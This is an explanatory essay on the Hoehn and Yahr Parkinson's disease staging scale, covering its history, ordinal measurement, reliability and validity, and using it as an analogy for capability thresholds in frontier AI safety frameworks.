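# The Hoehn and Yahr scale as a model for capability thresholds in AI safety frameworks

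## What is an ordinal scale, and why compare a disease stage with an AI threshold?

The Hoehn and Yahr scale grades how far Parkinson's disease has advanced. The neurologists Margaret Hoehn and Melvin Yahr published it in 1967, and doctors still use it to place a patient in one of five stages, from signs on one side of the body (Stage 1) to confinement to a bed or wheelchair unless someone helps (Stage 5). Since 2023, companies that build the most capable AI models have published their own grading systems. They describe levels of dangerous ability, test their models against the descriptions, and plan stronger safeguards for a model that reaches a given level. Neurologists and AI developers therefore both have to turn many observations of different kinds into one ranked label, and neurologists have nearly sixty years of experience using and criticising their scale, compared with about three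 for AI developers.

Parkinson's disease is a brain disorder that worsens over many years as nerve cells that produce the chemical messenger dopamine die. Its best-known signs affect movement: tremor, stiffness, slowness and, usually later, poor balance. Many patients also have depression, cognitive decline or trouble with automatic functions such as blood pressure. According to the Parkinson's Foundation's *Stages of Parkinson's*, trouble with balance and falls typically appears after about ten years. Ten years into the disease, one patient may shake badly but walk well, while another hardly shakes but keeps falling. To describe a hundred such patients in a line of text, a doctor needs a summary, and a stage is the shortest one available.

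A frontier AI safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve companies with such a policy in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains a capability threshold in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) as a specific ability that matters to some threat scenario and could pose unacceptable risk without countermeasures. A risk threshold instead quantifies the likelihood or severity of the outcome itself. One of Anthropic's capability thresholds covers AI systems that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) describes the logic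 as "if-then": if a model exceeds a certain level of ability, then the company should adopt stricter safeguards.

### Stevens's four types of scale

Disease stages and AI thresholds both put things in order, and the usual vocabulary for describing order comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946). Stevens, a Harvard psychologist, was answering a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science, which had debated for seven years whether anyone could measure human sensation. Its nineteen members disagreed mainly because they meant different things by "measurement". Their test case was a loudness scale that Stevens had helped devise, so he had a stake in the matter. He defined measurement broadly, as assigning numerals to objects or events according to rules, and then sorted scales by what the rules allow.

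For each type of scale, he worked out which changes to the numbers would keep the scale valid. The more changes a scale allows, the less information its numbers carry. A statistic is suitable for a scale only if it remains valid after any of the allowed changes.

| Scale | What an observer must be able to establish | Harmless changes to the numbers | Example | Statistics it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
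| Nominal | Whether two cases are the same | Any one-to-one swap | Numbers on football shirts | Count of cases, mode, contingency correlation |
| Ordinal | Which of two cases is greater | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals | Median, percentiles |
| Interval | Whether two differences are equal | *x′* = *ax* + *b*, with *a* > 0 | Temperature in Celsius, calendar dates | Mean, standard deviation, product-moment correlation |
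| Ratio | Whether two ratios are equal | *x′* = *ax*, with *a* > 0 | Length, weight, counts | Coefficient of variation |

Each scale also permits the statistics in the rows above it, so a ratio scale permits all of them. The table omits rank-order correlation because Stevens changed his mind about where it belongs. In 1946 he placed it with interval scales, reasoning that it assumes equal steps between ranks, but his 1959 version of the table, which *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces, puts it in the ordinal row.

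The median shows how the test works. When patients are ordered from mildest to most ill, the one in the middle stays in the middle however they are numbered, provided the numbers keep rising. A patient who sits exactly at the mean will generally stay there only if the renumbering stretches or shifts all the numbers evenly.

Disease stages are a standard example of an ordinal scale. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (2025) lists stage of cancer beside the Beaufort scale of wind force. For Parkinson's disease, Goetz, Poewe and colleagues (2004) explain in *Movement Disorder Society Task Force Report on the Hoehn and Yahr Staging* that Stage 2 is worse than Stage 1, but that researchers cannot assume the gap between them equals the gap between Stage 2 and Stage 3. They recommend describing a group by its median and range rather than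 its mean and standard deviation.

### How relabelling reverses a comparison

Averaging stages can mislead, as an invented example shows. Group A has two patients at Stage 2, while Group B has one at Stage 1 and one at Stage 4. The mean stage is 2 in Group A and 2.5 in Group B, so Group B looks worse off.

The five stages could instead be labelled 0, 5, 6, 7 and 8. This keeps their order, which is all an ordinal scale requires. Group A's patients now score 5 and 5, a mean of 5, and Group B's score 0 and 7, a mean of 3.5. Group A now looks worse off, although no patient's condition has changed.

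The result reverses because the new labels change the sizes of the steps. Under the usual labels, moving from Stage 1 to Stage 2 counts for one point and moving from Stage 2 to Stage 4 counts for two, so Group B's sicker patient outweighs its healthier one. Under the new labels, those moves count for five points and two. Which group is worse off therefore depends on how bad each move really is, which the scale doesn't measure. A neurologist may have good clinical reasons to think the move from Stage 2 to Stage 4 is much worse, but those reasons have to come from outside the scale. *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (Velleman and Wilkinson, 1993) quotes the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce's general warning from 1959 that, with the wrong statistic, a scientist's conclusions depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

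The median doesn't help with only two patients, because it is usually calculated by averaging the two middle values, which here gives the mean. It does help with an odd number of patients. If each group gains one Stage 3 patient, the medians are 2 for Group A and 3 for Group B. After relabelling they are 5 and 6, so Group B still ranks higher. The means still change order, with Group A's going from 2.33 to 5.33 and Group B's from 2.67 to 4.33.

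Some comparisons of means hold for any numerical labels that keep the stages in order. Suppose two groups of equal size are each ranked from mildest to most ill. If every patient in one group is at least as ill as the patient at the same rank in the other, that group's mean will never be lower under any such labels. Statisticians call this relation first-order stochastic dominance. It doesn't hold between Groups A and B, because Group B has both the mildest patient and the most ill.

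The same arithmetic applies to AI models. Many tests score them from 1 to 5 or from 0 to 10, and *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) warns that averaging these scores assumes they are evenly spaced, which may not be true. The paper proposes an ordered logistic model instead, which uses the data to estimate where one score gives way to the next along a continuous underlying ability. This model does not require even spacing, but it does assume that such an ability exists.

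### How strictly should anyone take this?

Stevens himself noted that most of the scales psychologists used were ordinal, that psychologists averaged the scores anyway, and that the results were often fruitful. He thought banning this would "probably serve no good purpose", but he claimed that such means are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal.

Textbook writers turned this into a set of rules, and statisticians objected. In a 1953 story by Frederic Lord, which Velleman and Wilkinson retell, a professor who sells football shirt numbers is accused of giving first-year students unusually low ones. Shirt numbers are nominal, so Stevens's table rules out averaging them. A statistician averages them anyway to test the accusation, arguing that the calculation doesn't depend on where the numbers came from. The complaint was about the numbers themselves, so their mean was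 relevant evidence. Whether an average makes sense depends on what someone wants to know. John Tukey added that all knowledge rests on approximation, and others ran simulations in which treating ordinal data as interval data made little difference. Velleman and Wilkinson conclude that forbidding statistics by scale type "does not work".

The dispute continues. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026), a paper on research into how people use computers, takes the stricter view. It cites work by Liddell and Kruschke against the common belief that averaging several ordinal answers produces something close to an interval scale.

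Stevens's critics are right in general but wrong about disease stages. Lord's professor faced a question about the shirt numbers themselves, whereas a researcher who compares two groups of patients uses stage numbers only as a stand-in for illness. Hoehn and Yahr also built the stages from more than one kind of sign, which is a reason to think the steps between them are uneven. The mild version of Stevens's rule is enough to justify reporting medians.

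Capability thresholds require less of the numbers, at least in their basic use. An if-then rule needs only a judgement that a model has or has not reached a level. This is the "greater or less" comparison that defines an ordinal scale, and it doesn't require knowing how far apart two levels are. The order itself is less certain. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, applies Stevens's types to AI and gives a leaderboard as the ordinal example, because it shows that one model beats another but not by how much. He warns that a single ranking of capability may not exist, because a model can be ahead on some tasks and behind on others. Frameworks reduce this problem by grading each area of risk separately, but it can return within an area if one model is better at planning an attack and another is better at carrying out the steps.

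### Anchors, reliability and validity

Any scale that relies on judgement needs anchors, the written descriptions used to decide which level a case belongs to. The anchor for Stage 3 combines impaired balance reflexes with physical independence. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) uses anchors to grade unsafe medical advice from AI models from 0 to 5. For advice about treatment, the anchor for severity 5 is "stop your insulin", and the anchor for severity 1 is a suggestion to try a saline rinse. The overall grade is the highest severity in any category. Taking the highest is valid on an ordinal scale because relabelling the levels without changing their order would not change which one is highest.

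Reliability is the degree to which repeated ratings of the same case agree. If two neurologists examine the same patient on the same morning and choose different stages, inter-rater reliability is poor. Validity is the degree to which a scale measures what it is meant to measure. A scale can be reliable without being valid, like a clock that is always ten minutes fast. Goetz and colleagues split validity into three questions: whether the scale appears to measure the right thing, whether its results match those of a trusted standard, and whether it covers the matters of interest. The second question is hard to answer in any field that has no trusted standard.

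A scale of illness might measure impairment or disability. An impairment is a sign that a doctor finds on examination, such as a tremor. Disability is what the disease stops the patient from doing in daily life. The two often increase together, but the same tremor disables a watchmaker more than a lecturer.

### Where the AI levels came from

Anthropic (2023) took its AI Safety Levels from biosafety rather than neurology, describing them as "modeled loosely after" the US government's biosafety levels, the standards for handling dangerous biological materials. It borrowed the main idea quite closely, since a biosafety level is a set of precautions and an AI Safety Level, according to a footnote in the policy, refers primarily to a set of safety measures and only colloquially to a model that needs them. Anthropic also acknowledged that the analogy is imperfect, because the highest biosafety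 levels cover pathogens that exist, while the higher AI levels were meant for systems that nobody had built. Anthropic has since moved partly away from this scheme. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps capability thresholds but bases its recommendations for the industry on strong arguments for safety "rather than AI Safety Levels".

The comparison with Hoehn and Yahr is analytical, since the scale and AI thresholds share no history, and nobody appears to have published it before. The nearest medical precedent is *Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026), in which a physician proposes a clinical science of AI models that includes anatomy, diagnosis and treatment. Jeong writes about disorders, but a model that crosses a capability threshold may be working exactly as its makers hoped. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaigning organisation, has compared tiers of AI risk to the five-tier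 US classification of drugs. Perrier had already applied Stevens's scale types to AI measurement.

Biosafety levels are a good model for what to do once the level is known. They are less useful for choosing a level from mixed and incomplete evidence, because a laboratory that works with a familiar pathogen can usually look up the recommended precautions. Neurologists have no such list, and they have to choose one number even when a patient's signs suggest different stages. AI developers are now in much the same position. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its pre-set capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected.

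Neurologists' experience with the Hoehn and Yahr scale is also useful because researchers still use the scale despite criticism, though not always in its original form. *STEP-PD* (2026), a study that trains software to classify the severity of Parkinson's disease, merges the scale's five stages into two categories, mild (Stages 1 and 2) and moderate to severe (Stages 3 to 5).

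## How was the Hoehn and Yahr scale built?

Margaret Hoehn and Melvin Yahr devised their scale at Columbia University as part of a study of the course of parkinsonism, a term that covers all forms of the disorder, including Parkinson's disease. Yahr had joined the neurology department in 1948 and worked mainly on Parkinson's for the rest of his career, according to the Columbia University Health Sciences Library's *Melvin D. Yahr L-dopa Case Records*. The Parkinson's Foundation's *Research Milestones* describes Hoehn as one of the foundation's postdoctoral fellows. They published their paper, "Parkinsonism: onset, progression and mortality", in the journal *Neurology* in 1967.

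When Hoehn and Yahr began their study, parkinsonism had been familiar for over 150 years and was rarely hard to diagnose, so few researchers had looked closely at how much patients differed or how large groups of them fared over time. Patients varied in age of onset, leading signs, speed of decline and eventual disability. Doctors also disagreed about which treatments worked. Hoehn and Yahr blamed this partly on the variability and partly on the lack of information about the disease's usual course.

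Hoehn (2002), in *5 Stages of Parkinson's Disease*, a commentary for a patients' organisation, explained how staging helps with such disagreements. With adequate therapy, a Stage 2 patient can become almost normal, while a Stage 4 patient will still have symptoms and never improves as dramatically. As an invented example, suppose a drug helps 80% of Stage 2 patients and 20% of Stage 4 patients. If one clinic gives it to 90 Stage 2 patients and 10 Stage 4 patients, 74 of the 100 will improve. At a clinic with the opposite mix, 26 will improve. If neither clinic reports its patients' stages, their doctors could disagree about the drug for years, even though it works equally well at both for patients at the same stage.

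### The patients of 1949 to 1964

The study covered patients from 1949 to 1964. *Classification of advanced stages of Parkinson's disease* (Krüger, Klucken and colleagues, 2017) reports that about 25% of them were severely disabled or dead within five years of onset. The share was 67% after five to nine years and 80% after ten to fourteen. These figures group patients who needed help getting dressed with those who had died, so they don't show how often the disease was fatal.

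The original study classed Stages 1 to 3 as minimally disabling and Stages 4 and 5 as severely disabling, according to MDCalc's *Modified Hoehn and Yahr Scale for Parkinson's Disease*, an online calculator for doctors. The scale puts the stages in order, but researchers still have to decide where "severe" begins, and some draw the main line elsewhere. The *STEP-PD* study groups Stage 3 with the moderate to severe cases. Krüger and colleagues call the move from Stage 2 to Stage 3 a milestone because trouble with walking and balance then becomes an obvious disability.

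Some patients did much better than the percentages suggest. A small group kept their balance for more than ten years, and some had no severe disability even after twenty. The length of a patient's illness is therefore a poor guide to their condition, which is a good reason to grade patients by their present state. Goetz and colleagues stress that Hoehn and Yahr never suggested that patients generally start at Stage 1 and pass through every stage in turn. Some patients already have signs on both sides when the disease begins, and many never reach Stage 5. Hoehn advised patients with unsteady balance not to watch fearfully for signs of dependence.

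None of this reflects treatment with levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, because doctors adopted it only in the late 1960s. They had other treatments before then, but the Parkinson's Foundation calls levodopa the first medication to truly relieve the symptoms. Yahr himself helped to establish the drug, which changed the course of the disease. He led one of the earliest randomised trials of it, and he and his colleagues published the results of a double-blind trial in 1969, within two years of the scale's publication.

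In *Mortality in Levodopa-Treated Parkinson's Disease* (2014), Morgan, Currie and colleagues use two figures from the 1967 paper to describe the period before levodopa. Patients died at 2.9 times the rate of the general population, after adjustment for age, sex and race, and were ill for 9.4 years on average. Morgan and colleagues found an average of 12 years in their own sample of 211 patients who had taken levodopa and died between 1984 and 2002. They note that better general health care could explain some of the increase.

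A more recent figure is close to the 80% of 1967, but we can't tell from the two whether patients do better now that levodopa is available. Krüger and colleagues cite a study that followed 142 patients from 2000 to 2012, in which about 77% had reached an advanced outcome ten years after diagnosis. The later researchers counted dementia and postural instability as advanced outcomes, and a patient with postural instability may be only at Stage 3. They also measured time from diagnosis, which can come years after onset.

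### Five stages and four dividing lines

Hoehn's commentary repeats the original definitions and explains how to tell neighbouring stages apart. The table shortens the longer ones.

| Stage | Definition | What separates it from the stage below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Unilateral involvement only, usually with minimal or no functional impairment" | (lowest stage) |
| 2 | "Bilateral or midline involvement, without impairment of balance" | Signs on both sides of the body, or along its midline |
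| 3 | First sign of impaired righting reflexes, when the patient turns or when an examiner pushes the patient | Unsteadiness, even if slight |
| 4 | Severely disabling disease in a patient who can still stand and walk without help | The patient can no longer live alone |
| 5 | "Confinement to bed or wheelchair unless aided" | The patient can no longer stand and walk without help |

"Unilateral" means on one side of the body. Midline signs affect the face, voice or trunk, and include a blank expression, fading speech and a stoop. The "functional impairment" in Stage 1 means disability. Righting reflexes are the rapid, automatic movements that stop a person from falling. The examiner tests them by pushing a patient who is standing with feet together and eyes closed.

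Hoehn was strict about the dividing lines. A patient stays at Stage 3 as long as they can still live alone, however hard that has become. A patient at Stage 2 may be slow enough to annoy others but can still carry out every daily activity. She explained that the scale gives weight to balance because its loss is one of the most dangerous features of parkinsonism, is one of the hardest to treat, and, in doctors' general experience, comes before later disability.

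Small changes in wording can move a patient from one stage to another. The patients' organisation that published Hoehn's commentary printed its own chart of the five stages above it, and the chart differs from Hoehn's definitions. The chart puts a patient who can walk a little with assistance at Stage 4 and reserves Stage 5 for people who cannot stand or walk even with help. Under Hoehn's definitions, a patient who needs help to stand and walk is already at Stage 5. The chart also lists a blank face under Stage 1, whereas Hoehn treats loss of expression on both sides of the face as a midline sign, which belongs to Stage 2.

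Goetz and colleagues also found some inconsistency in the original wording, since the definition of Stage 1 mentions how well the patient functions but the definition of Stage 2 doesn't. They point out that Hoehn and Yahr wrote before methods for designing clinical scales had fully developed.

Unlike a capability threshold, a Hoehn and Yahr stage doesn't determine what to do next. MDCalc suggests options a doctor might consider, such as physical therapy or planning for care, but notes that no specific recommendations are based on the stage alone.

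### What a stage combines, and what it can't reveal

Hoehn called her method "rather a potpourri". It combines the symptoms patients report, the signs doctors find and what patients can still do. The four dividing lines between stages therefore rest on different kinds of evidence. A doctor can settle the first two by examining the patient, because they depend on where the signs are and how the patient responds to a push. The line between Stages 3 and 4 depends on how the patient manages at home, so the doctor usually has to ask the patient or the family. The last line concerns standing and walking, which a doctor can watch.

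The practical reason for combining them was that a single label gives another doctor a rough idea of both the disease and the person's life. Hoehn thought the definitions precise enough to avoid the confusion that words like "mild" and "moderate" cause. She didn't expect the stage to be a full description by itself, though. One of her examples of a proper description adds the side and the duration: a 64-year-old with Stage 3 disease, worse on the left side, of seven years' duration.

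The drawback is that a stage doesn't correspond to any single underlying thing. Hoehn warned that patients don't spend the same number of years at each stage and that no stage necessarily corresponds to a given amount of brain damage. Stage 1 shows why a doctor can't infer the damage from the signs. It may consist of a tremor that comes and goes in one hand, or an arm that swings too little in an old home movie, and sometimes neither a careful examination nor the most advanced technology can confirm the diagnosis. This difficulty also qualifies the 1967 paper's opening remark that parkinsonism is rarely difficult to diagnose.

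Later work on brain tissue supports her warning. Pathologists use a separate system, the Braak stages, to track abnormal protein deposits as they spread from the lower brainstem and the area for smell to the midbrain and finally the cortex. Krüger and colleagues report that other researchers have questioned this system because the extent of the deposits doesn't match how ill patients are, and some healthy people have them too. One theory is that the brain's movement system has a large reserve, so it can lose a good deal before symptoms appear. If that is right, two people at the same Hoehn and Yahr stage could have different amounts of damage.

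### Four invented patients

The definitions work smoothly when the signs get worse together. The following patients are harder to place.

The first is a carpenter whose right arm shakes so violently that he has stopped working and his wife has to dress him. His left side is normal and his balance is good. A doctor who starts at the bottom of the scale will stop at Stage 1 because his signs are on one side only, while one who starts at the top will find that he can walk but can't live alone, which points to Stage 4. He is at Stage 1. Hoehn explains in her commentary that she and Yahr put the word "usually" into the definition of that stage because of rare patients like him, whose one-sided signs are severely disabling. Goetz and colleagues agree that one-sidedness decides such cases.

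The second patient is a teacher with severe stiffness, slowness and tremor on both sides. She has given up her job and takes an hour to dress, but she manages without help. When the doctor pushes her, she steadies herself at once. She is at Stage 2 because she has signs on both sides and intact balance.

If her tremor worsened until someone else had to dress and feed her, the definitions would conflict, because her balance would still fit Stage 2 but her dependence would fit Stage 4. Hoehn gave almost exactly this case, a patient incapacitated by tremor whose balance is intact, as one where her method is "not applicable". The word "usually" resolves the carpenter's case, but the definition of Stage 2 doesn't include it.

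The third patient is a shop manager with a faint tremor in both hands. He works full time and lives alone, but when the doctor pushes him, he staggers and would fall if nobody caught him. His impaired balance puts him at Stage 3, however mild his other signs are. He may stay there for many years, because some patients with slightly poor balance keep their independence that long. If he had a tremor in only one hand, he would still be at Stage 3, and he might have moved there directly from Stage 1.

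The carpenter is at the mildest stage, the teacher is next, and the shop manager is at the most severe, but the disease limits the carpenter's life most and the shop manager's least. This is a more serious fault than the uneven steps that made averages unreliable, because the stages rank these patients' disability in the wrong order. Goetz and colleagues think such patients are too uncommon to matter much in large groups, because stages generally rise with other measures of how patients function. That is reasonable for a researcher describing five hundred people, but it doesn't help a doctor who knows only one patient's stage.

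The fourth patient, an accountant, takes levodopa (Sinemet), and its effect wears off between doses. At seven in the morning, before her first tablet, she can walk to the bathroom unaided but can't wash or dress without her husband, so she is at Stage 4. By half past eight the drug is working. She is a little stiff on both sides, but she keeps her balance when pushed and gets herself ready for work, so she is at Stage 2. By noon the drug has worn off and she is back at Stage 4.

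Hoehn solved this by recording both stages. She would describe this patient as "Stages II/IV", where the first number is the patient's best state, which doctors call "on", and the second is her worst, or "off". Averaging them would give Stage 3, which means poor balance and full independence, but that doesn't describe her at either seven o'clock or half past eight. A researcher who can record only one number will write 2 or 4, depending on the time of the patient's appointment.

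## How well has the scale been validated?

Neurologists adopted the Hoehn and Yahr scale before testing it. It was the second most common outcome measure in randomised drug trials for Parkinson's disease published between 1966 and 1998, after the Unified Parkinson's Disease Rating Scale (UPDRS), which adds up scores for dozens of separate signs and difficulties. Yet the earliest reliability study that Goetz and colleagues cite dates from 1988, twenty-one years after Hoehn and Yahr published their paper.

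In 2004, Goetz and colleagues reviewed the published tests of the scale for the Movement Disorder Society and found few. Yahr was one of their expert consultants and died before the review appeared. The review was therefore not fully independent of the scale's creators, although it listed the scale's faults at length.

### Do two doctors choose the same stage?

The obvious way to test reliability is to have two doctors stage the same patients and count how often they match. The raw percentage is too generous, because two doctors who guessed would sometimes match as well. Researchers usually correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

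kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when the doctors always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. In the invented example below, two doctors stage the same 100 patients, none of whom is at Stage 5.

| | Doctor B: Stage 1 | Doctor B: Stage 2 | Doctor B: Stage 3 | Doctor B: Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Doctor A: Stage 1** | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
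| **Doctor A: Stage 2** | 1 | 34 | 10 | 0 |
| **Doctor A: Stage 3** | 0 | 10 | 21 | 4 |
| **Doctor A: Stage 4** | 0 | 0 | 4 | 11 |

The doctors agree on the 70 patients along the diagonal. Each doctor puts 5% of patients at Stage 1, 45% at Stage 2, 35% at Stage 3 and 15% at Stage 4. If they had assigned stages at random in these proportions, they would have agreed on 0.05² + 0.45² + 0.35² + 0.15² = 0.35, or 35% of patients. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35), or about 0.54, which means the doctors achieved just over half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

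Goetz and colleagues reviewed studies from 1988 and 1991 that found kappas between 0.44 and 0.71 for agreement between raters. If chance agreement were 35%, two raters would assign the same stage to about 64 to 81 of every 100 patients. Agreement held up among both movement disorder specialists and inexperienced trainees, so experience seemed to matter little.

The range is hard to interpret because it mixes ordinary kappas with weighted ones, which give partial credit for small disagreements. One common version counts a two-stage disagreement as four times as bad as a one-stage one. All 30 disagreements in the table are one stage apart, and the same ratings have a weighted kappa of about 0.77 by that version, compared with an ordinary kappa of 0.54. The doctors in a study with a kappa of 0.71 may therefore have been no more consistent than those in a study with a kappa of 0.44.

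By 2004 nobody had published a test–retest study, in which the same doctor stages the same patients twice. Without one, a change from Stage 2 in January to Stage 3 in June is hard to interpret, because the patient may have got worse or the doctor may have judged the same slight stagger differently. Doctors also had no teaching manual or video for the scale, and no standard way to perform and judge the push that tests balance. Training has improved since then. According to the International Parkinson and Movement Disorder Society's *MDS-Unified Parkinson's Disease Rating Scale (MDS-UPDRS)*, the society offers a certificate course in its 2008 revision of the UPDRS, which includes the Hoehn and Yahr scale.

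A newer test gave a much better result. In *Inter-rater variability in motor function assessment in Parkinson's disease*, De Deus Fonticoba, Santos García and Macías Arribí (2019) had a neurologist and a specialist nurse assess 50 patients, and the two chose the same stage for 49 of them. Chance can't explain this, since kappa would be 0.90 even if the expected chance agreement were 80%. Of the individual signs they scored, the pair agreed most on postural stability, which separates Stage 2 from Stage 3, and least on gait.

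The study's conditions favoured agreement, though. Both raters specialised in Parkinson's disease and worked at the same centre, and they saw each patient in the same drug state, which was "off" for 48 of the 50. In an ordinary clinic, one doctor might see a patient before her morning tablet and another after it. The study shows that two specialists can apply the definitions consistently, but not how consistently doctors in general apply them.

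### Does the stage match other measures of illness?

Raters could agree with each other and still measure the wrong thing. Researchers usually check for this by comparing a scale with a trusted standard, but Goetz and colleagues found no direct test of the Hoehn and Yahr scale against one. Most researchers had instead used it as the standard for judging newer scales.

Those comparisons can't validate the scale. Suppose a researcher designs a new scale that also gives great weight to balance and little to the hands. The two scales will agree closely, and both will give a mild rating to a watchmaker whose tremor has ended his career. Their agreement shows that one can replace the other, but not that either ranks patients correctly. Goetz and colleagues thought the evidence pointed to adequate validity against a standard, "or at least convergent validity". Convergent validity, which means that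 measures of related things rise together, is the better description.

Goetz and colleagues report that the Hoehn and Yahr stage correlates highly with the UPDRS and several other Parkinson's scales, and that quality of life is worse at higher stages. The stage's relationship with measures of self-care was inconsistent.

Brain imaging is more persuasive evidence because it doesn't depend on a doctor's impression of the patient. One study used a tracer that attaches to dopamine-releasing nerve endings and found less of it at higher stages, though only for Stages 1 to 3. Other researchers followed patients over time and found that their stages rose as dopamine activity on their scans fell. These are trends across groups, so they are compatible with Hoehn's warning that a stage doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of brain damage.

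The most detailed later comparison is by Martínez-Martín, Rojo-Abuin and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of four scales for global severity evaluation in Parkinson's disease*. They assessed 433 patients in seven countries with four summary ratings: the Hoehn and Yahr stage, a doctor's overall impression, the patient's own impression, and the Clinical Impression of Severity Index (CISI-PD). The CISI-PD is the sum of a doctor's scores, each from 0 to 6, for motor signs, disability, complications of treatment and cognition. The researchers used rank correlations to check how well each rating matched more detailed measures. A rank correlation of 1 means that two measures put patients in exactly the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated. The table omits minus signs, which appear only because some measures give healthier patients higher scores.

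| Detailed measure | Hoehn and Yahr | Doctor's impression | CISI-PD | Patient's impression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence in daily life | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Motor examination | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Quality of life | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Years with the disease | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Depression | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Anxiety | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

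The stage does well for a single-digit score. Its best result is for independence in daily life, partly because the line between Stages 3 and 4 is itself a judgement about independence. The CISI-PD does as well or better on every row of this table, but the gaps are no more than 0.09. Martínez-Martín had helped to devise the CISI-PD, so he had a stake in the result. The index also includes an item for disability, which gives it an advantage in predicting disability.

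When the researchers reduced each rating to mild, moderate or severe, the Hoehn and Yahr category matched the doctor's overall impression for 78.5% of patients and the patient's own impression for 58%.

A high correlation can also hide a problem that doesn't rise steadily from stage to stage. Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-dependent clinical burden in hospitalized Parkinson's disease*, studied 125 patients in a Chinese hospital, all of whom had a recorded drop in blood pressure on standing. The median motor score rose from 18 below Stage 3 to 35 at Stage 3 and 62.5 at Stages 4 and 5. But recorded sleep problems and past fractures were most common at Stage 3. Across the same three groups, the rates were 30%, 59% and 45% for sleep problems and 5%, 38% and 30% for fractures.

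The fall in fractures is probably due to who happened to be in the sample. A history of fracture can't disappear as a patient gets worse, and the last two percentages represent only 11 of 29 patients and 6 of 20. The peak in sleep problems only just remained after adjustment for age, sex, length of illness and several medicines.

### Too few patients at either end

Goetz and colleagues considered the evidence strongest for Stages 2 to 4. In the large studies they reviewed, Stages 2 and 3 accounted for 52 to 77% of patients, while Stages 1 and 5 had the fewest. A correlation across a whole sample mostly reflects patients in the middle stages, so it could be high even if the scale sorted very mild or very advanced patients badly.

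Martínez-Martín and colleagues had the same difficulty, with only about 15 patients at Stage 5. Among them, the correlation between the CISI-PD and the patient's own impression was −0.02. Doctors and patients might judge very advanced disease in unrelated ways, but with 15 people the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The researchers also excluded people with more than mild cognitive decline, because they needed reliable answers from patients, so little can be learned from their sample about patients with both advanced movement problems and dementia.

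### Does the stage improve when treatment works?

A patient's stage often doesn't change when treatment improves their symptoms. Goetz and colleagues describe six double-blind trials of a drug that improved UPDRS scores, only one of which reported a significant improvement in stage. Stage 2 patients don't regularly return to Stage 1, even when treatment helps them noticeably. The teacher in the earlier example takes an hour to dress. If a drug cut that to twenty minutes, her life would be much easier, but she would still be at Stage 2 because she would still have signs on both sides and good balance.

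A move from one stage to another usually matters to the patient, but smaller changes matter too, and the scale misses them. A trial that used only the stage as its outcome could easily lead researchers to reject a useful drug.

### Why Stage 3 matters for prognosis

The scale is better at predicting what will happen to a patient, particularly once balance fails. In a 2000 study led by Goetz, UPDRS scores stayed stable at Stage 2 as doctors raised patients' medication, but worsened after patients reached Stage 3 despite further adjustments. Other research in the 2004 review links Stage 3 to a higher risk of dementia and shorter survival.

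These findings are stronger evidence of validity than agreement with another rating scale, because the definition of Stage 3 doesn't include dementia or death. They may have a biological explanation. Krüger and colleagues report that walking problems and falls often occur alongside cognitive impairment, which suggests that they involve overlapping brain circuits.

Reaching Stage 3 early can also cast doubt on a diagnosis of Parkinson's disease. Several less common disorders, including multiple system atrophy and progressive supranuclear palsy, can look like Parkinson's at first but generally affect balance much sooner. Muller and colleagues (2000), in *Progression of Hoehn and Yahr stages in parkinsonian disorders*, examined 81 cases confirmed by pathology, 18 of Parkinson's disease and 63 of these atypical disorders. None of the Parkinson's patients had reached Stage 3 within a year of their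 first motor symptoms, compared with 72% of the others. The time to each stage didn't help tell the atypical disorders apart. Once patients needed a wheelchair, survival was equally short in both groups.

Eighteen patients is a small sample for a rule. Finding no early cases among them is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%, and even a much lower rate would matter because Parkinson's disease is far more common than the atypical disorders. Suppose that, of 1,000 new patients, 900 have Parkinson's disease and 100 have an atypical disorder. By Muller's figure, 72 of the 100 will reach Stage 3 within a year. If no Parkinson's patients do, early Stage 3 always means an atypical disorder. If 5% do, they add 45 patients, and only 72 of the 117 early cases, about 62%, have an atypical disorder. Goetz and colleagues say that such rapid progression places a diagnosis of Parkinson's disease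 "in serious doubt", which seems right as long as doctors treat it as a reason to investigate further.

### How long do patients spend at each stage?

*Progression of Parkinson's disease as evaluated by Hoehn and Yahr stage transition times* (Zhao and colleagues, 2010) used the records of 695 patients in Singapore to measure how long patients take to move from one stage to the next. It used survival analysis, which can include patients who hadn't yet moved on when their records ended.

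The original scale has only four steps between stages, but they reported five median times because they used a version with an extra Stage 2.5. This stage is for patients whose balance is slightly affected but who recover when pushed.

| Step | Median time |
|---|---|
| Stage 1 to 2 | 20 months |
| Stage 2 to 2.5 | 62 months |
| Stage 2.5 to 3 | 25 months |
| Stage 3 to 4 | 24 months |
| Stage 4 to 5 | 26 months |

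On the original scale, the move from Stage 2 to Stage 3 would therefore take roughly 87 months. This figure is approximate because medians can't strictly be added. It is still more than three times as long as any other step, which supports Hoehn's remark that patients don't spend equal time at each stage.

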